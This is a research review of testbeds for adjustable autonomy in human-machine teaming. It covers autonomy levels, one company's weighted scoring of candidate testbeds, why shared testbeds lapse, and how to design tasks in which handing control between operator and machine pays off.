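# Testbeds for Adjustable Autonomy Research: What They Require and What Is Missing

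## What adjustable autonomy is and what a test of it must show

Adjustable autonomy means changing, while a system runs, which decisions the system makes itself and which a person makes. The term is used mostly in robotics and in work on multi-agent systems (software in which several programs pursue a common goal), where machines can do much of a job but need a person for the rest. In *Adjustable autonomy*, a review of 171 papers, Mostafa, Ahmad and Mustapha (2019) describe a system that can work under different degrees of autonomy and transfer control between its operators. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020) emphasizes that the level of autonomy changes while the system carries out a plan, often because limits on what it may do unaided tighten or loosen.

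Adjustable autonomy requires that the level of autonomy can change during a task. Many systems in the literature don't meet this requirement. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, found that these systems offer several levels but have a person choose one at the start and keep it to the end.

### A drone and a crane

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a drone photographs a line of electricity pylons along a route it has planned from a map. Its operator, who shares control with it, watches the video feed while doing other work. At the sixth pylon, a crane that isn't on the map blocks the route. The drone stops, hovers and signals for help. The operator takes control, flies the drone around the crane and hands control back. The drone then resumes its route at the seventh pylon.

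Authority over the flight path has changed hands twice. Each change is called a transfer of control, and the rule that decides when the level of autonomy changes is called the switching policy. For the first transfer, the policy was a rule in the code to stop and ask if an obstacle is missing from the map, and for the second it was the operator's judgement that the way was clear.

All this went smoothly because the operator was there to answer. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) states the problem formally, in a way that also covers an operator who is unavailable. An agent *A* has a role *ρ* in a joint task *α* and faces a decision *d*. Any member of a set *E* = {*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ}, which usually includes the agent, can make *d*. The agent can transfer control of *d* to a member of *E*, or it can ask for a change in the coordination constraints, the conditions that tie its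 role to everyone else's. For the drone, *d* is the way around the crane, *E* contains the drone and the operator, and a change in the constraints might be a message telling the repair crew to expect the photographs ten minutes late. The formulation assumes that an agent that transfers control can't be sure when the decision will come or how good it will be. So the agent usually has to guard against a late decision, and sometimes against one that comes too soon.

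In this example, only control of the flight path shifted; the camera could have kept shooting on the drone's own schedule. *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) lists what a designer must decide: which aspects of autonomy vary, who varies them and when, whether they change in steps or continuously, and whether the changes are meant to prevent problems or correct them. The aspects include permissions (what the system may do alone), obligations (how many tasks it has) and capabilities (what information it can access).

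### Who starts the change

The drone started the first transfer and the operator started the second, so the design is mixed-initiative, meaning that either party may change the level of autonomy. Under what Chiou and colleagues call human-initiative control, only the person may change it, so the operator would have had to notice the crane unprompted. A designer can also let only the system change the level.

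Each choice has drawbacks. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey of work on people who direct groups of robots, points out that an operator already overloaded by the task must also find time to delegate, and that a late decision can harm the whole mission. Some evidence suggests that letting the machine switch as well reduces this burden. In Chiou and colleagues' experiment with a simulated robot, mixed-initiative control led to better navigation than human-initiative control, lowered the operators' workload, and improved their performance on a side task that involved mentally rotating three-dimensional objects. In their experiment with a physical robot, however, the operator and the switching software came into conflict over control.

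Researchers use the terms for adjustable autonomy inconsistently. Contreras, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2024), in *A Mini-Review on Mobile Manipulators with Variable Autonomy*, use "variable autonomy" as the umbrella term, "adjustable" where only humans can change the level and "sliding" where machines can. Methnani and colleagues treat "variable" and "adjustable" as synonyms. The 2018 survey of human-swarm teaming uses "adjustable" when the human decides and "adaptive" when the software does, while *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018) makes the same division but calls the human-led kind "adaptable". *Test Agents* (2018), a paper on software testing, defines adaptive autonomy as the ability of agents to change their own levels as circumstances change. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, the agent itself hands over control, which would not count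 as adjustable under the definition that only humans can change the level.

The broad sense of "adjustable" is more useful for testing because it lets an experimenter vary who may start a change in autonomy. Comparing two published results on "adjustable autonomy" first requires checking who could start such a change in each study.

In shared control, by contrast, the person and the machine steer together, for instance when software blends its own steering with the operator's joystick commands, so control need not pass from one to the other. More of the research has gone into shared control, at least for mobile manipulators (robots that can both travel and handle objects). Contreras and colleagues searched for papers on these robots and got 235 results for "shared autonomy" and 24 for "variable autonomy".

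### Levels of autonomy

A level of autonomy is a defined division of decisions and actions between person and system. The best-known scale is the engineer Tom Sheridan's. *Live Document*, an online survey of human-robot interaction, gives the scale in ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it presents every option, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 only one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. From level 7 upward it acts without asking. It reports afterwards at level 7, reports on request at level 8, and at level 9 makes a report only when its program calls for one. At level 10 it acts with no reference to the person.

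The drone is at about level 7 on its planned route if it reports each leg as it finishes. Level 1 doesn't quite describe flying it around the crane by hand, because the drone is still sending video and probably still holding itself steady against the wind. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, deal with this by giving separate levels to four functions, which are gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting.

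| Function | On the planned route | At the crane |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Drone films and tracks its position | Drone, as before |
| Analysis | Drone compares what it detects with the map | Operator judges whether the crane is moving; drone measures the distance |
| Decision | Drone picks the path | Operator picks the path |
| Action | Drone flies | Operator steers; drone keeps itself steady |

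*Formulating layered adjustable autonomy for unmanned aerial vehicles* (Mostafa, Ahmad and colleagues, 2017) describes a drone system with a similar split, in which autonomy is assessed separately when an agent selects a task, selects its actions and executes them. The paper reports that the layers reduce the extra workload that adjustable autonomy can put on people.

A single number for a whole system is therefore a rough average. *Live Document* cites Miller and Parasuraman, who advise applying such scales to each subtask instead. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 papers and found that 235 stated or implied a definition of autonomy, while 238 used the word only as a label, as in "autonomous vehicle". They point to one study in which more autonomy led to more trust in the robot and another in which it led to less. They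 explain that the first seems to have measured how little a human intervened and the second how clever the robot was. They also reject the assumption that 90% human involvement leaves 10% for the robot, because the operator and the machines can both be busy, as with a swarm of drones. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that these frameworks predict human performance well enough to guide design.

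Experimenters can still use levels, but "level 5" is safest as a label for a condition the experimenter set up, accompanied by a written account of who makes which decisions.

Researchers are still proposing new scales for software agents. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) has five levels of autonomy, adapted from work by Feng and others, which set where a person checks the work and who is accountable for it. It separates these from five levels of agency, which describe how far the agent's actions reach. Whether an action can be reversed is a matter of agency, because a person's approval doesn't make a permanently deleted file recoverable.

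### The question a test has to answer

A test of adjustable autonomy must show whether changing a machine's level of autonomy at particular moments worked better than leaving the level unchanged. A test of an autonomous system only measures how well the machine works alone, for example by counting the usable photographs a drone takes of pylons without human help. Chiou and colleagues state a similar hypothesis, that timely switching during a task can improve performance compared with robots whose level cannot change mid-task.

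So the good outcome at the crane proves very little, because the drone might have found its own way around before the operator looked up, or the operator might have flown the whole line better by hand. To find out, an experimenter needs fixed-level baselines, which are comparison runs in which the level of autonomy never changes. The drone is in charge throughout one run, and the operator is in charge throughout the other. The answer will also depend on how much time and attention the handover takes.

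A run tests the person, the machine and the switching policy together, so a single score cannot show how much each contributed. A skilled pilot can score well despite a bad policy. If the drone is very capable, almost any policy looks fine because it has little effect on the result. A policy can also bring in the operator at the right moment, but the run can still fail if the video feed gives the operator too little information.

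Variation between people makes this worse. Chiou and colleagues say their early experiments showed that personality, experience with robots or video games, and ways of exploring a map can produce large variance in the results. When operators choose the level of autonomy themselves, their choices depend partly on temperament. In the group's earlier work, operators changed level because performance was dropping or the situation called for it, but also because they had a favourite level and tended to return to it. If a human-initiative experiment comes out badly, the reason may be only that its operators preferred to drive the robot themselves.

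### The parts of a testbed

A testbed is a reusable platform for experiments of this kind. Researchers have few that they can share, but a testbed's parts are easy to identify in a careful one-off study. In an earlier experiment that Chiou and colleagues describe, operators guided a remotely controlled robot through a maze-like arena, using a laptop, a joypad, a mouse and a screen that showed a map, the robot's status and its video.

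The task consists of the arena and the goal. It has to include moments when the party better suited to be in control changes. Experimenters often create these moments with perturbations, which are events inserted to disturb the work, such as a blocked path or a lost signal. The autonomy controls are the levels and the means of switching between them. Here there were two levels: the operator either clicked a destination and let the robot drive there, or drove it with the joypad. Recording has to capture both the final result and process measures, which describe how the parties shared and did the work. As process measures, Chiou and colleagues' later study reports the time operators spent at each level, how often the level changed and how demanding the work felt. The comparison conditions are the fixed-level baselines and any rival switching policies.

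Finally, a test needs people or simulated users, which are programs (now usually language models) that play the human part. Human operators all need the same training, and Chiou and colleagues complain that some of the literature lacks standardized training, statistical analysis or a proper explanation of the protocol.

### Validity

A platform can have all of these parts and still produce wrong results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) frames the main risks as questions that also apply well to adjustable autonomy testbeds.

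Construct validity concerns whether a test measures what its makers claim. A test lacks it if the pylon route is so clear that the drone never needs help, because the score then reflects only flying skill. A narrower mistake is to score only what is easy to count. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a review of 84 papers on AI evaluation in which 83% covered technical performance, 30% included human-centred evaluation and only 15% combined the two. A test of adjustable autonomy needs both, since it measures how a person and a machine work together.

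Dannels (2018) defines internal validity as confidence that the specified cause is responsible for the observed effect. A test lacks it if every operator flies the fixed-level run first and the adjustable run second, because practice alone could produce the gain. The guidelines for randomized trials also distinguish between assigning people to a condition and having them use it. An operator who had the switch and never touched it still belongs to the adjustable group, so that group's average is weak evidence of how switching affects the operators who do it.

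External validity means that a result holds outside the test, with other people, tasks and systems. A result would lack it if handovers helped students in a calm simulator but didn't help a working crew dealing with gusts and a lagging video feed.

These aims conflict. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in a standard text on experimental design, warn that no method guarantees validity and that randomizing often improves internal validity but hampers external validity. Chiou and colleagues acknowledge that studies like theirs can hardly control every confounding factor. They ran one experiment with a simulated robot in a test arena and a second with a real robot in a realistic environment.

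## The shortage of shared testbeds

*Adjustable autonomy* examines 78 of its 171 papers in detail. The works it cites apply the idea so widely that no single task would let an experimenter compare them all. They include a field study of software that switches electricity tariffs, an interface for rescue robots, robot teams for large-scale assembly, unmanned boats for flood relief, and software that puts course material in order.

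The explicit calls for testbeds come from human-AI teaming, a neighbouring field that studies how people and software agents work together on a task. Much of that work keeps the agent's level of autonomy fixed, so these calls apply only partly to adjustable autonomy.

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies report for the Air Force Research Laboratory, found little research or guidance on evaluating human-AI teams at the limits of the AI's abilities. It made methods for testing teams at and beyond those limits a research objective. This matters for adjustable autonomy because those limits are often where a person should take over. The report also described a deep-learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, that was about as accurate as human specialists in controlled tests but had problems those tests missed and proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. Still,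 a researcher could meet the report's objective with a better protocol on existing software, without a new platform.

*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) lists five research priorities from the US Navy's Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific. "Generating testbeds" comes second, after measures of effectiveness. A Navy workshop drew up the list while narrowing down the National Academies' much longer set of objectives, so the two lists aren't independent. Paul and colleagues responded by building another testbed, a flight simulator called STAR-SKY.

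Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, also want standardized testbeds. They compare their survey of the field with 12 earlier ones and find that nine ignored testbeds and three covered them only in part. They make the comparison to show what their own survey adds, and a testbed can exist without appearing in any survey. But the gap in coverage may help explain why a laboratory that needs a testbed has trouble finding out what others have built.

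### One company's search

All of these are statements of need. Asiala, McCarthy and Huang (2023) offer better evidence in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, because they tried to find a testbed they could use. Asiala and McCarthy's employer, Sonalysts, a US company that makes military training and simulation software, wanted to start a research programme on human-AI teams and had planned to build its own testbed.

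Sonalysts first asked researchers in human-AI teaming and military specialists with command and control experience what a testbed should offer. The surveys mixed open questions with statements that people rated for agreement. Several respondents said that Sonalysts should look at existing testbeds before making a new one. This surprised the company. McCarthy and Asiala (2023) explain in a later summary, *Defining a Research Testbed for Manned-Unmanned Teaming Research*, that their first look at the literature had found no "consensus" testbed and that each laboratory had developed its own.

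To compare candidates, the team needed a list of desirable features. It picked out the ideas that recurred in researchers' written answers and added the features it had proposed in the rating questions, for a total of 289 entries. It sorted these into more than a hundred categories, dropped any with fewer than three entries and merged those that overlapped. That left 23 features, which the team grouped under eight criteria.

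| Criterion | Weight | What earns a rating of 7 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection and performance measures | 3 | Rich recording, with room for new measures |
| Implementation | 3 | Quick and cheap to develop or modify |
| Teaming | 2 | Flexible team size and mix of people and agents; all communication recorded |
| Scenario authoring | 2 | Tools for writing varied, tailored scenarios |
| Task features | 2 | Demanding information processing; many ways to adjust difficulty |
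| Data processing | 1 | Several export formats, statistics and charts |
| System architecture | 1 | Modular design with tools for changing it |
| Agents | 1 | Well-defined interfaces for adding agents |

The weights came from a formula. Each feature received a score

*w* = (*A* + *T*)/6 + *p*,

where *A* is how strongly respondents agreed with it (from 1 to 3, or 0 if no rating question covered it) and *T* is 1, 2 or 3 depending on whether neither group, one group or both groups raised it in their written answers. The last term, *p*, reflects Sonalysts' own ranking of the 23 features: it adds a third of a point for features near the top and subtracts a third for those near the bottom.

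Collecting process measures had *A* = 2.54 and *T* = 3 and ranked in the middle of the company's list, so it scored about 0.92. Open-source code had *A* = 2.13 and *T* = 2 but ranked 20th, which lowered its score from 0.69 to 0.36. Low cost had no rating question, but it ranked first and scored 0.67. The team then combined the feature scores within each criterion and gave a weight of 3 to any criterion more than one standard deviation above the average, 2 to the others above average and 1 to those below it.

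The formula gave implementation, which covers cost and speed, a weight of 1. Asiala and colleagues raised it to 3 because the surveys had included few questions about cost and the company was paying for the project itself. The change made little difference, since the same five candidates rank highest with the original weight.

Sonalysts' top four priorities were cost, speed, conflicts between individual and team goals, and control over the quality of the information that players receive, none of which came from the surveys. The company ranked collaboration between laboratories 21st, just below open-source code, although survey respondents had rated both highly. The final totals therefore reflect what suited Sonalysts much more than which testbed would be easiest for a whole field to share.

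### Scores and rejections

After a literature search and a first check on availability, the team scored eleven candidates. Two of its researchers rated each one out of 10 on every criterion, for a maximum weighted total of 150. They discussed ratings that were more than two points apart, corrected any misunderstandings and let real disagreements stand.

| Candidate | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Main obstacle for Sonalysts |
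|---|---|---|---|
| ASIST Dragon | 101 | 101 | AI can advise but not act as a teammate |
| Neverwinter Nights | 94 | 106 | Closed source code |
| ASIST Saturn+ | 87 | 95 | AI can advise but not act as a teammate |
| Blocks World for Teams | 85 | 78 | Support has ended; security concerns |
| Black Horizon | 75 | 85 | Players compete individually |
| *Overcooked*-style "Salad" | 62 | 66 | Two or three players |
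| *Overcooked*-style "Onion Soup" | 59 | 59 | Two players |
| *Overcooked*-style "Apple Juice" | 51 | 52 | Two players, one kitchen |
| *Overcooked*-style "Sushi" | 48 | 35 | Two players; no link to the code |
| *Overcooked*-style "Gather Ingredients" | 35 | 36 | One player |
| *Overcooked! 2* | 36 | 27 | No modification, no software agents |

The ASIST testbeds are search-and-rescue and bomb-disposal games in *Minecraft*, from a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. *Neverwinter Nights* is a commercial role-playing game that an earlier group had turned into a testbed called SABRE. In Blocks World for Teams, people and agents fetch coloured blocks in a set order. In Black Horizon, Sonalysts' own game, players steer satellites.

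The raters based their totals mainly on published descriptions rather than hands-on testing. One rater scored ASIST Dragon at least as high as every rival and the other ranked it second, although it wasn't due to launch until the autumn, months after the report came out. The raters disagreed about how easily agents could be added to *Neverwinter Nights*, with one giving it 2 and the other 6, and the team still planned to buy the game to find out.

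Five candidate testbeds stood out. Sonalysts rejected Black Horizon first, because its players compete and the company wanted to study teams. By December 2023 it had rejected the other four too. McCarthy and Asiala report that it ruled out SABRE because it wasn't open source, the two ASIST testbeds because their architecture didn't support artificial teammates, and Blocks World for Teams because it raised security problems. Sonalysts went back to planning its own testbed, a game in which a team races to find and recover objects in space, and was still working out whether it could afford to build it and release the code.

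That outcome is good evidence that one well-informed company, Sonalysts, couldn't find what it needed. But its requirements were demanding: teams of at least four, military-style interdependence, agents that act as full teammates, and software that meets defence security rules. A university group studying one operator and one agent could do without most of these, and some of the low-scoring testbeds might suit it well.

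### Why testbeds disappear

Some testbeds end with the project that pays for them. The contractor Cubic built the Agile-Teams Testbed (AT2B) for DARPA, but the project failed and then stopped. Only advice from a pilot test remains. For example, instructors of officer cadets found the reviews after each game session useful, and the developers learned that a task must be hard enough for experimental effects to show.

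Researchers at Iowa State University discontinued MazeWorld, a maze game for studying teamwork, before they had fully developed it. They had started with the aspects of teamwork they wanted to measure, worked out which behaviours would reveal them, and designed the game to call for those behaviours. Asiala and colleagues admired this approach and suggested borrowing it. Other groups can copy the method, but they can't run experiments on the platform.

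In other cases the software works but outsiders can't get it, so they can only read about the experiments it was used for. RT4T, a three-dimensional successor to Blocks World for Teams, appears to have no public code. The designers of the sushi game didn't link to their code either, and both raters gave the game zero for implementation, although one of them thought highly of its data collection.

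Commercial games solve some of these problems, since a publisher has already paid for the graphics and game design, and players often enjoy the task. But the publisher also decides what an experimenter can change. *Overcooked! 2*, in which players prepare meals in a shared kitchen under a time limit, has no way to connect a software agent. Researchers who used the unmodified game had a person secretly play the agent's part, a method known as Wizard of Oz. This method can show how people treat a supposed AI partner, but it is a much weaker test of adjustable autonomy because every transfer of control would really be between humans.

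Several groups got around the restriction by writing their own kitchens, but none of these became a shared platform. The onion-soup version has five layouts that demand different amounts of coordination. The apple-juice version runs on a different game engine and seems to have a single kitchen. The salad version varies the dividers and recipes. In "Gather Ingredients", a lone agent has to learn to move each of its four legs. Four of the five groups put their code online, but the games differ so much that a switching policy written for one kitchen would need rewriting for the next, and nobody could compare the scores.

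*Neverwinter Nights* is a middle case. Its source code is closed, but the publisher supplies editing tools, a scripting language and an interface for extensions, and an active community of players makes new material. The SABRE researchers used a cityscape from that community in place of the game's usual medieval setting. A NATO project then used SABRE to study multinational teamwork, having teams of four search the city for hidden weapons. But SABRE wasn't available to Sonalysts, which would have had to build an equivalent with the game's tools.

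Dependence on a game can also tie a testbed to an old version of that game. The ASIST testbeds need *Minecraft* 1.11.2 because they are built on Project Malmo, an open research platform for which Microsoft used that version. The code that ASIST added is open source, but the game is not. Staying on one version helps keep experiments comparable over the years, but every new user has to install and secure old software.

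An open-source licence allows anyone to maintain a testbed, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will. Blocks World for Teams has a GNU General Public License, so anyone may copy, change and redistribute it. Many researchers have adapted it, but its main developers have stopped supporting it.

The openness researchers asked for can also be a drawback for a defence contractor. Sonalysts must consider the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a US security standard for companies that do military work. Asiala and colleagues doubted that open-source games would satisfy it, since any developer can contribute code, and they set aside the strategy game *Spring* and four others without scoring them. They had the same concern about Blocks World for Teams, partly because much of its development took place outside the United States. A university laboratory might not have these concerns, but if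 military and academic groups can't run the same software, they can't easily check each other's results.

### What is actually scarce

Many testbeds already exist. In *Crew Training Enhancement and Systems Testbed (C-TEST)*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, Burford, Teo and colleagues (2019) reviewed 74 experiments on human-agent teaming by researchers at US defence laboratories and their co-authors, and identified the six testbeds used most often. They then looked for software that the Army could adapt for crew training and listed 58 simulations, leaving out some that were no longer active. Not all 58 would suit an experiment with a human operator, since some are models of human performance or general tools for simulating crowds of agents. But the list also omits familiar laboratory tasks such as NASA's Multi-Attribute Task Battery, which simulates cockpit work.

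So the respondents who told Sonalysts to use an existing testbed had a point, but when the company followed up, the advice was hard to act on. Its report records responses from nine specialists. One suggested Blocks World for Teams and another the ASIST programme. Four named other people to ask, and two knew of no suitable open-source testbed. The ninth, Marc Steinberg of the Office of Naval Research, said that there were many "low end" testbeds but few that would support good research. Nine people are a small sample, but the company had reason to expect that they would know.

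Their answers fit what Burford and colleagues found from the other direction. No common database showed which experiments had used which simulations, so the team suspected that its own search was incomplete. Researchers also had no central process for sending their results back to a simulation's developers for the next version. A laboratory can therefore easily build something that already exists, and a developer may never learn which features other people need.

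It is harder to say whether there is a shortage of testbeds that can change the level of autonomy during a run, because none of the 23 features Sonalysts asked about concerns moving control between a person and an agent partway through a task. The closest feature is that either a person or an agent should be able to fill each role, but an experimenter could satisfy that by assigning the roles beforehand and keeping them fixed. Such a testbed could run the fixed-autonomy baselines but not the adjustable-autonomy condition they are meant to be compared with.

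A testbed could therefore score 150 out of 150 and still be useless for adjustable autonomy. ASIST Dragon is a partial example. Three human players carry out its missions while an AI advisor sends them messages, so the AI has no task of its own to give up or take over. By contrast, both raters gave the onion-soup kitchen 1 out of 10 for teaming, but it already has a person and an agent working on the same task, which is enough players to test adjustable autonomy. It would still need a way to switch control, but adding one is less work than building a new environment.

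Other platforms were designed for such switching from the start. The six common testbeds in the Army report include Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA), for supervising drones, and the Mixed Initiative Experimental testbed (MIX), for working with robots at varied levels of automation. Experiments in the report also compared no automation, static automation, and "adaptable" and "adaptive" automation. These examples come from a small group within American military research, but they show that researchers have built the right sort of testbed. STAR-SKY, a recent testbed from France, Canada and the United States, includes an AI that can recommend taking over part of the flying.

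The evidence is strongest for a shortage of testbeds that an outside group can obtain, modify and rely on for several years. ALOA and MIX illustrate the problem of continuity. The Army report traces them to publications from 2005 and 2008, but of the two, only MIX was on its 2019 list of 58 simulations. ASIST is the clearest attempt to address the shortage. Its researchers released Saturn+'s code, sample agents and data from 113 teams that had used it. They designed Dragon to form teams and collect data online around the clock without an administrator. They also planned extensive technical support for outside users of Dragon, which is rare in this field. That support was planned only for 2024 to 2025, so a group that adopts Dragon in late 2026 should expect to maintain it alone.

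## Tasks in which control needs to change hands

A task for studying adjustable autonomy should contain situations that favour different levels of autonomy, and the differences must be large enough to outweigh the drawbacks of switching. If one level is best from start to finish, the best policy is to pick that level and keep it. A laboratory can then learn nothing about adjustable autonomy from the task, even with good software, a capable agent and a working way to switch levels.

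### What switching is worth

Let *p*(*s*) be the share of the task that falls in situation *s*, *B*(*s*) the score of the best level in that situation, *F* the average score of the best fixed level and *K* the total cost of switching. The value of adjustment is

*V* = Σ *p*(*s*) *B*(*s*) − *F* − *K*,

where the sum covers every situation in the task.

Take an invented task that is calm half the time and an emergency the other half, with scores out of 100.

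| | Calm | Emergency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| High autonomy throughout | 90 | 40 | 65 |
| Low autonomy throughout | 70 | 80 | 75 |
| Best level in each situation | 90 | 80 | 85 |

Perfect switching scores 10 points higher than the best fixed autonomy level. If the task needs two switches and each lowers the score by 4 points, perhaps because the operator loses time working out what is going on, the gain shrinks to 2 points. An experimenter would struggle to detect a gain that small among the ordinary differences between operators.

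If high autonomy scored 85 in emergencies instead of 40, it would be the best level in both situations, and perfect switching would gain nothing over never switching. Such a task could reveal that a policy switches needlessly, but researchers couldn't use it to rank policies by how well they time a change.

The mix of situations matters as much as the scores. With the original scores and the same two switches, adjustment improves the result only if emergencies take up between 20% and 60% of the time. Real emergencies are usually much rarer, so a realistic scenario can be a poor test of adjustable autonomy. At 5%, perfect switching would gain 2 points before the switching penalty and lose 6 after it, unless the scoring counted a failed emergency far more heavily than a slow calm phase.

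The timing of switches also affects the score. If the policy leaves autonomy high for the first fifth of each emergency, it scores 40 points lower during a tenth of the task, which lowers its overall score by 4 points. After the penalty for switching, it scores 73, which is worse than keeping autonomy low throughout.

Computer scientists make the same comparison when they choose among programs for hard search problems. *Comparing Algorithm Selection Approaches on Black-Box Optimization Problems* (2023) compares a perfect case-by-case selector, the "virtual best solver", with the program that performs best on average, the "single best solver". The gap between them is the most that selection could gain. In *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (2018), the perfect selector was on average 31.8 times faster than the best single program on the 2017 problems that measured running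 time.

The benefit of choosing well can also be very small. *Graph Neural Network-based Algorithm Selection for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2026) tested selectors on the problem of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. In two of its comparisons, the best single program tied with the perfect selector on 90.3% and 96.3% of the test cases, leaving few cases on which a good selector could beat a bad one. A testbed for adjustable autonomy can have the same problem, and nobody will notice unless the experimenter first measures how well each level of autonomy performs in each situation.

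Noise in those measurements inflates the apparent gain, because the level that scores higher in a situation may have done so partly by luck. If two levels are really equal and each measured average has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 5 points, the higher-scoring level will look about 2.8 points better than it is, on average. *F* is inflated less because it averages over situations. With ten equally common situations, this leaves a false gain of about 1.9 points, nearly as much as the real gain in the invented task. Choosing the best level for each situation from one set of runs and scoring it on another corrects this.

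The formula also treats the mix of situations as fixed, but the level of autonomy can change that mix. A drone that flies fast on its own may run into more trouble than one that a cautious operator steers. *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team* (2020) accounts for this with a version of the Markov decision process, a model in which each action affects the probabilities of what happens next. Its switching policy uses the current state and who was in control a moment earlier, and the aim is to minimize expected cost over the whole run. This model is better for designing a policy, but the simple formula is enough to show whether a task is worth running.

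### What the task has to contain

Each party must do some part of the task worse than the other. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021) handicapped the person and the robot in turn. Operators guided a simulated robot through a disaster site to find a victim and return. At one point, artificial noise corrupted the robot's laser range readings for 30 seconds, which made its own navigation worse and gave the person a reason to drive. At another, the operator had to solve mental-rotation puzzles for 30 seconds and was told to put them ahead of driving, which was a reason to let the robot drive.

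Chiou and colleagues used the same two kinds of handicap in their 2019 experiments. They found that operators who could switch modes navigated better than operators restricted to a single mode, such as driving by joypad. We would expect this result if adjustment has a positive value. But the experimenters created the reasons to switch, so the result doesn't show how often operators would have such reasons in a real search.

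Reasons to switch control may be less common than designers expect. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) examined when a person and a model together make better forecasts than either alone. This depends heavily on whether they make the same errors, and current models didn't naturally meet the conditions on a range of real forecasting problems. Prompts meant to make the models' errors differ from people's had little effect. Combining two forecasts is a different task from handing over control of a robot, but the same obstacle applies, because transferring control doesn't help if the person and the machine fail in the same places.

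Control has more reason to change hands when each party knows something the other doesn't. If the drone and the operator see exactly the same things, whichever has better judgement should probably make every decision. If only the operator can see that the crane is about to swing, the operator's judgement is worth having at that moment. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) works this out mathematically for a person who receives AI advice. The pair can outperform both the person alone and the AI alone only while the AI is good enough to help but not good enough to replace the person, and that range narrows as their information overlaps more. Blocks World for Teams creates private information with a simple rule that players see what is in a room only while they are inside it.

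The switching policy also needs some way to recognize the situation. According to the survey *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018), large gains from case-by-case selection are likely only if the programs are good at different cases and the selector has informative clues about which case it faces that take little computation to obtain. A policy can't time a switch well for an emergency that gives no sign until it is over.

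The task must penalize delay, or the best policy would be to stop and ask about every decision. It must also penalize handovers, or a policy could switch control back and forth every second without losing anything. An experimenter can deduct points for each switch, which is easy to control. A more realistic penalty comes from the work itself, as when an operator who has been busy elsewhere must find the robot on the map before steering it. This kind of penalty is harder to measure and varies from person to person.

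Finally, the experimenter needs to be able to set the difficulty. Asiala and colleagues wanted to adjust uncertainty and time pressure as well as the quality of the players' information. Separate controls matter because a control changes the value of adjustment only if it lowers one party's performance more than the other's, as laser noise does. Taking 20 points off every score in the invented task makes it much harder, but perfect switching still beats the best fixed level by 10 points. Adjustable difficulty also keeps a testbed useful as agents improve. Once a new navigation system can handle the old noise, the experimenter can add more, though at some point the noise will no longer resemble anything a real sensor produces.

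The task can also be too hard for the person. Asiala and colleagues warn that in a complicated game, noise from incompetent play can hide an experiment's effect until people have learned the basics.

### How much the parties depend on each other

Asiala and colleagues classify testbeds by how relevant the task is to real work, how sophisticated its agents can be, and how much team members depend on one another. They think this last property, interdependence, is probably the most important, and it is the only one of the three for which they found an established measure.

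Arthur, Edwards and colleagues (2005), in *Team Task Analysis*, measured workflow on a five-point scale. Four of the levels are patterns of teamwork taken from earlier research, and the lowest, which they added, is for work done outside a team. The last column of the table below applies the scale to the hypothetical pylon inspection.

| Level | How the work flows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Not a team task | One person works alone, outside the team | The operator fills in a timesheet |
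| 2. Pooled | Members work separately and their results add up | The drone inspects one line while the operator inspects another from a truck |
| 3. Sequential | Work passes from member to member, mostly one way | The drone takes photographs and the operator checks them |
| 4. Reciprocal | Work goes back and forth over time | The operator asks for closer shots, and the drone takes them and sends them back |
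| 5. Intensive | Members diagnose and solve a problem together | The drone measures the gaps around the crane while the operator judges its movement, and together they settle on a route |

A second scale, "team relatedness", asked how far a person could do a task alone, from 1 ("easily") to 5 ("definitely not").

Arthur and colleagues tested both scales using *Steel Beasts*, a tank simulation. Teams of four students fought 13 enemy tanks with two of their own, each crewed by a gunner and a commander who also drove. The researchers set the difficulty so that one tank couldn't complete the mission without the other. They divided the work into 34 tasks, 18 for one person and 16 that needed the team, so that they could check the ratings against a known answer. After ten one-hour sessions over two weeks, the players rated every task. Complete data came from 52 players in 13 teams.

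The players agreed well, with coefficients between 0.80 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement. They rated team tasks higher than individual tasks on both scales. The averages were 3.57 and 2.70 for workflow, a gap of 1.71 standard deviations, and 2.97 and 2.17 for relatedness, a gap of 1.08 standard deviations. For any given task, ratings on the two scales were only weakly correlated, at 0.25 on average, so Arthur and colleagues recommend using both.

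The averages are less reassuring than the gaps, because players gave the tasks that the researchers had designed to be beyond one person a relatedness score of about 3, which meant "I can perform this task alone with some difficulty". Designers who build interdependence into a task should check whether players experience it.

Teams that rated the whole mission as more interdependent also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.74. Arthur and colleagues suggest that those teams had understood what the mission demanded. But the players gave their ratings after the last game, so a team that had played well together may have remembered more teamwork. The study included only 13 teams, all made up of male students, so the correlation is suggestive at most. A later chapter by Arthur, Villado and Bennett adds data from operational settings and reports initial support for the scales.

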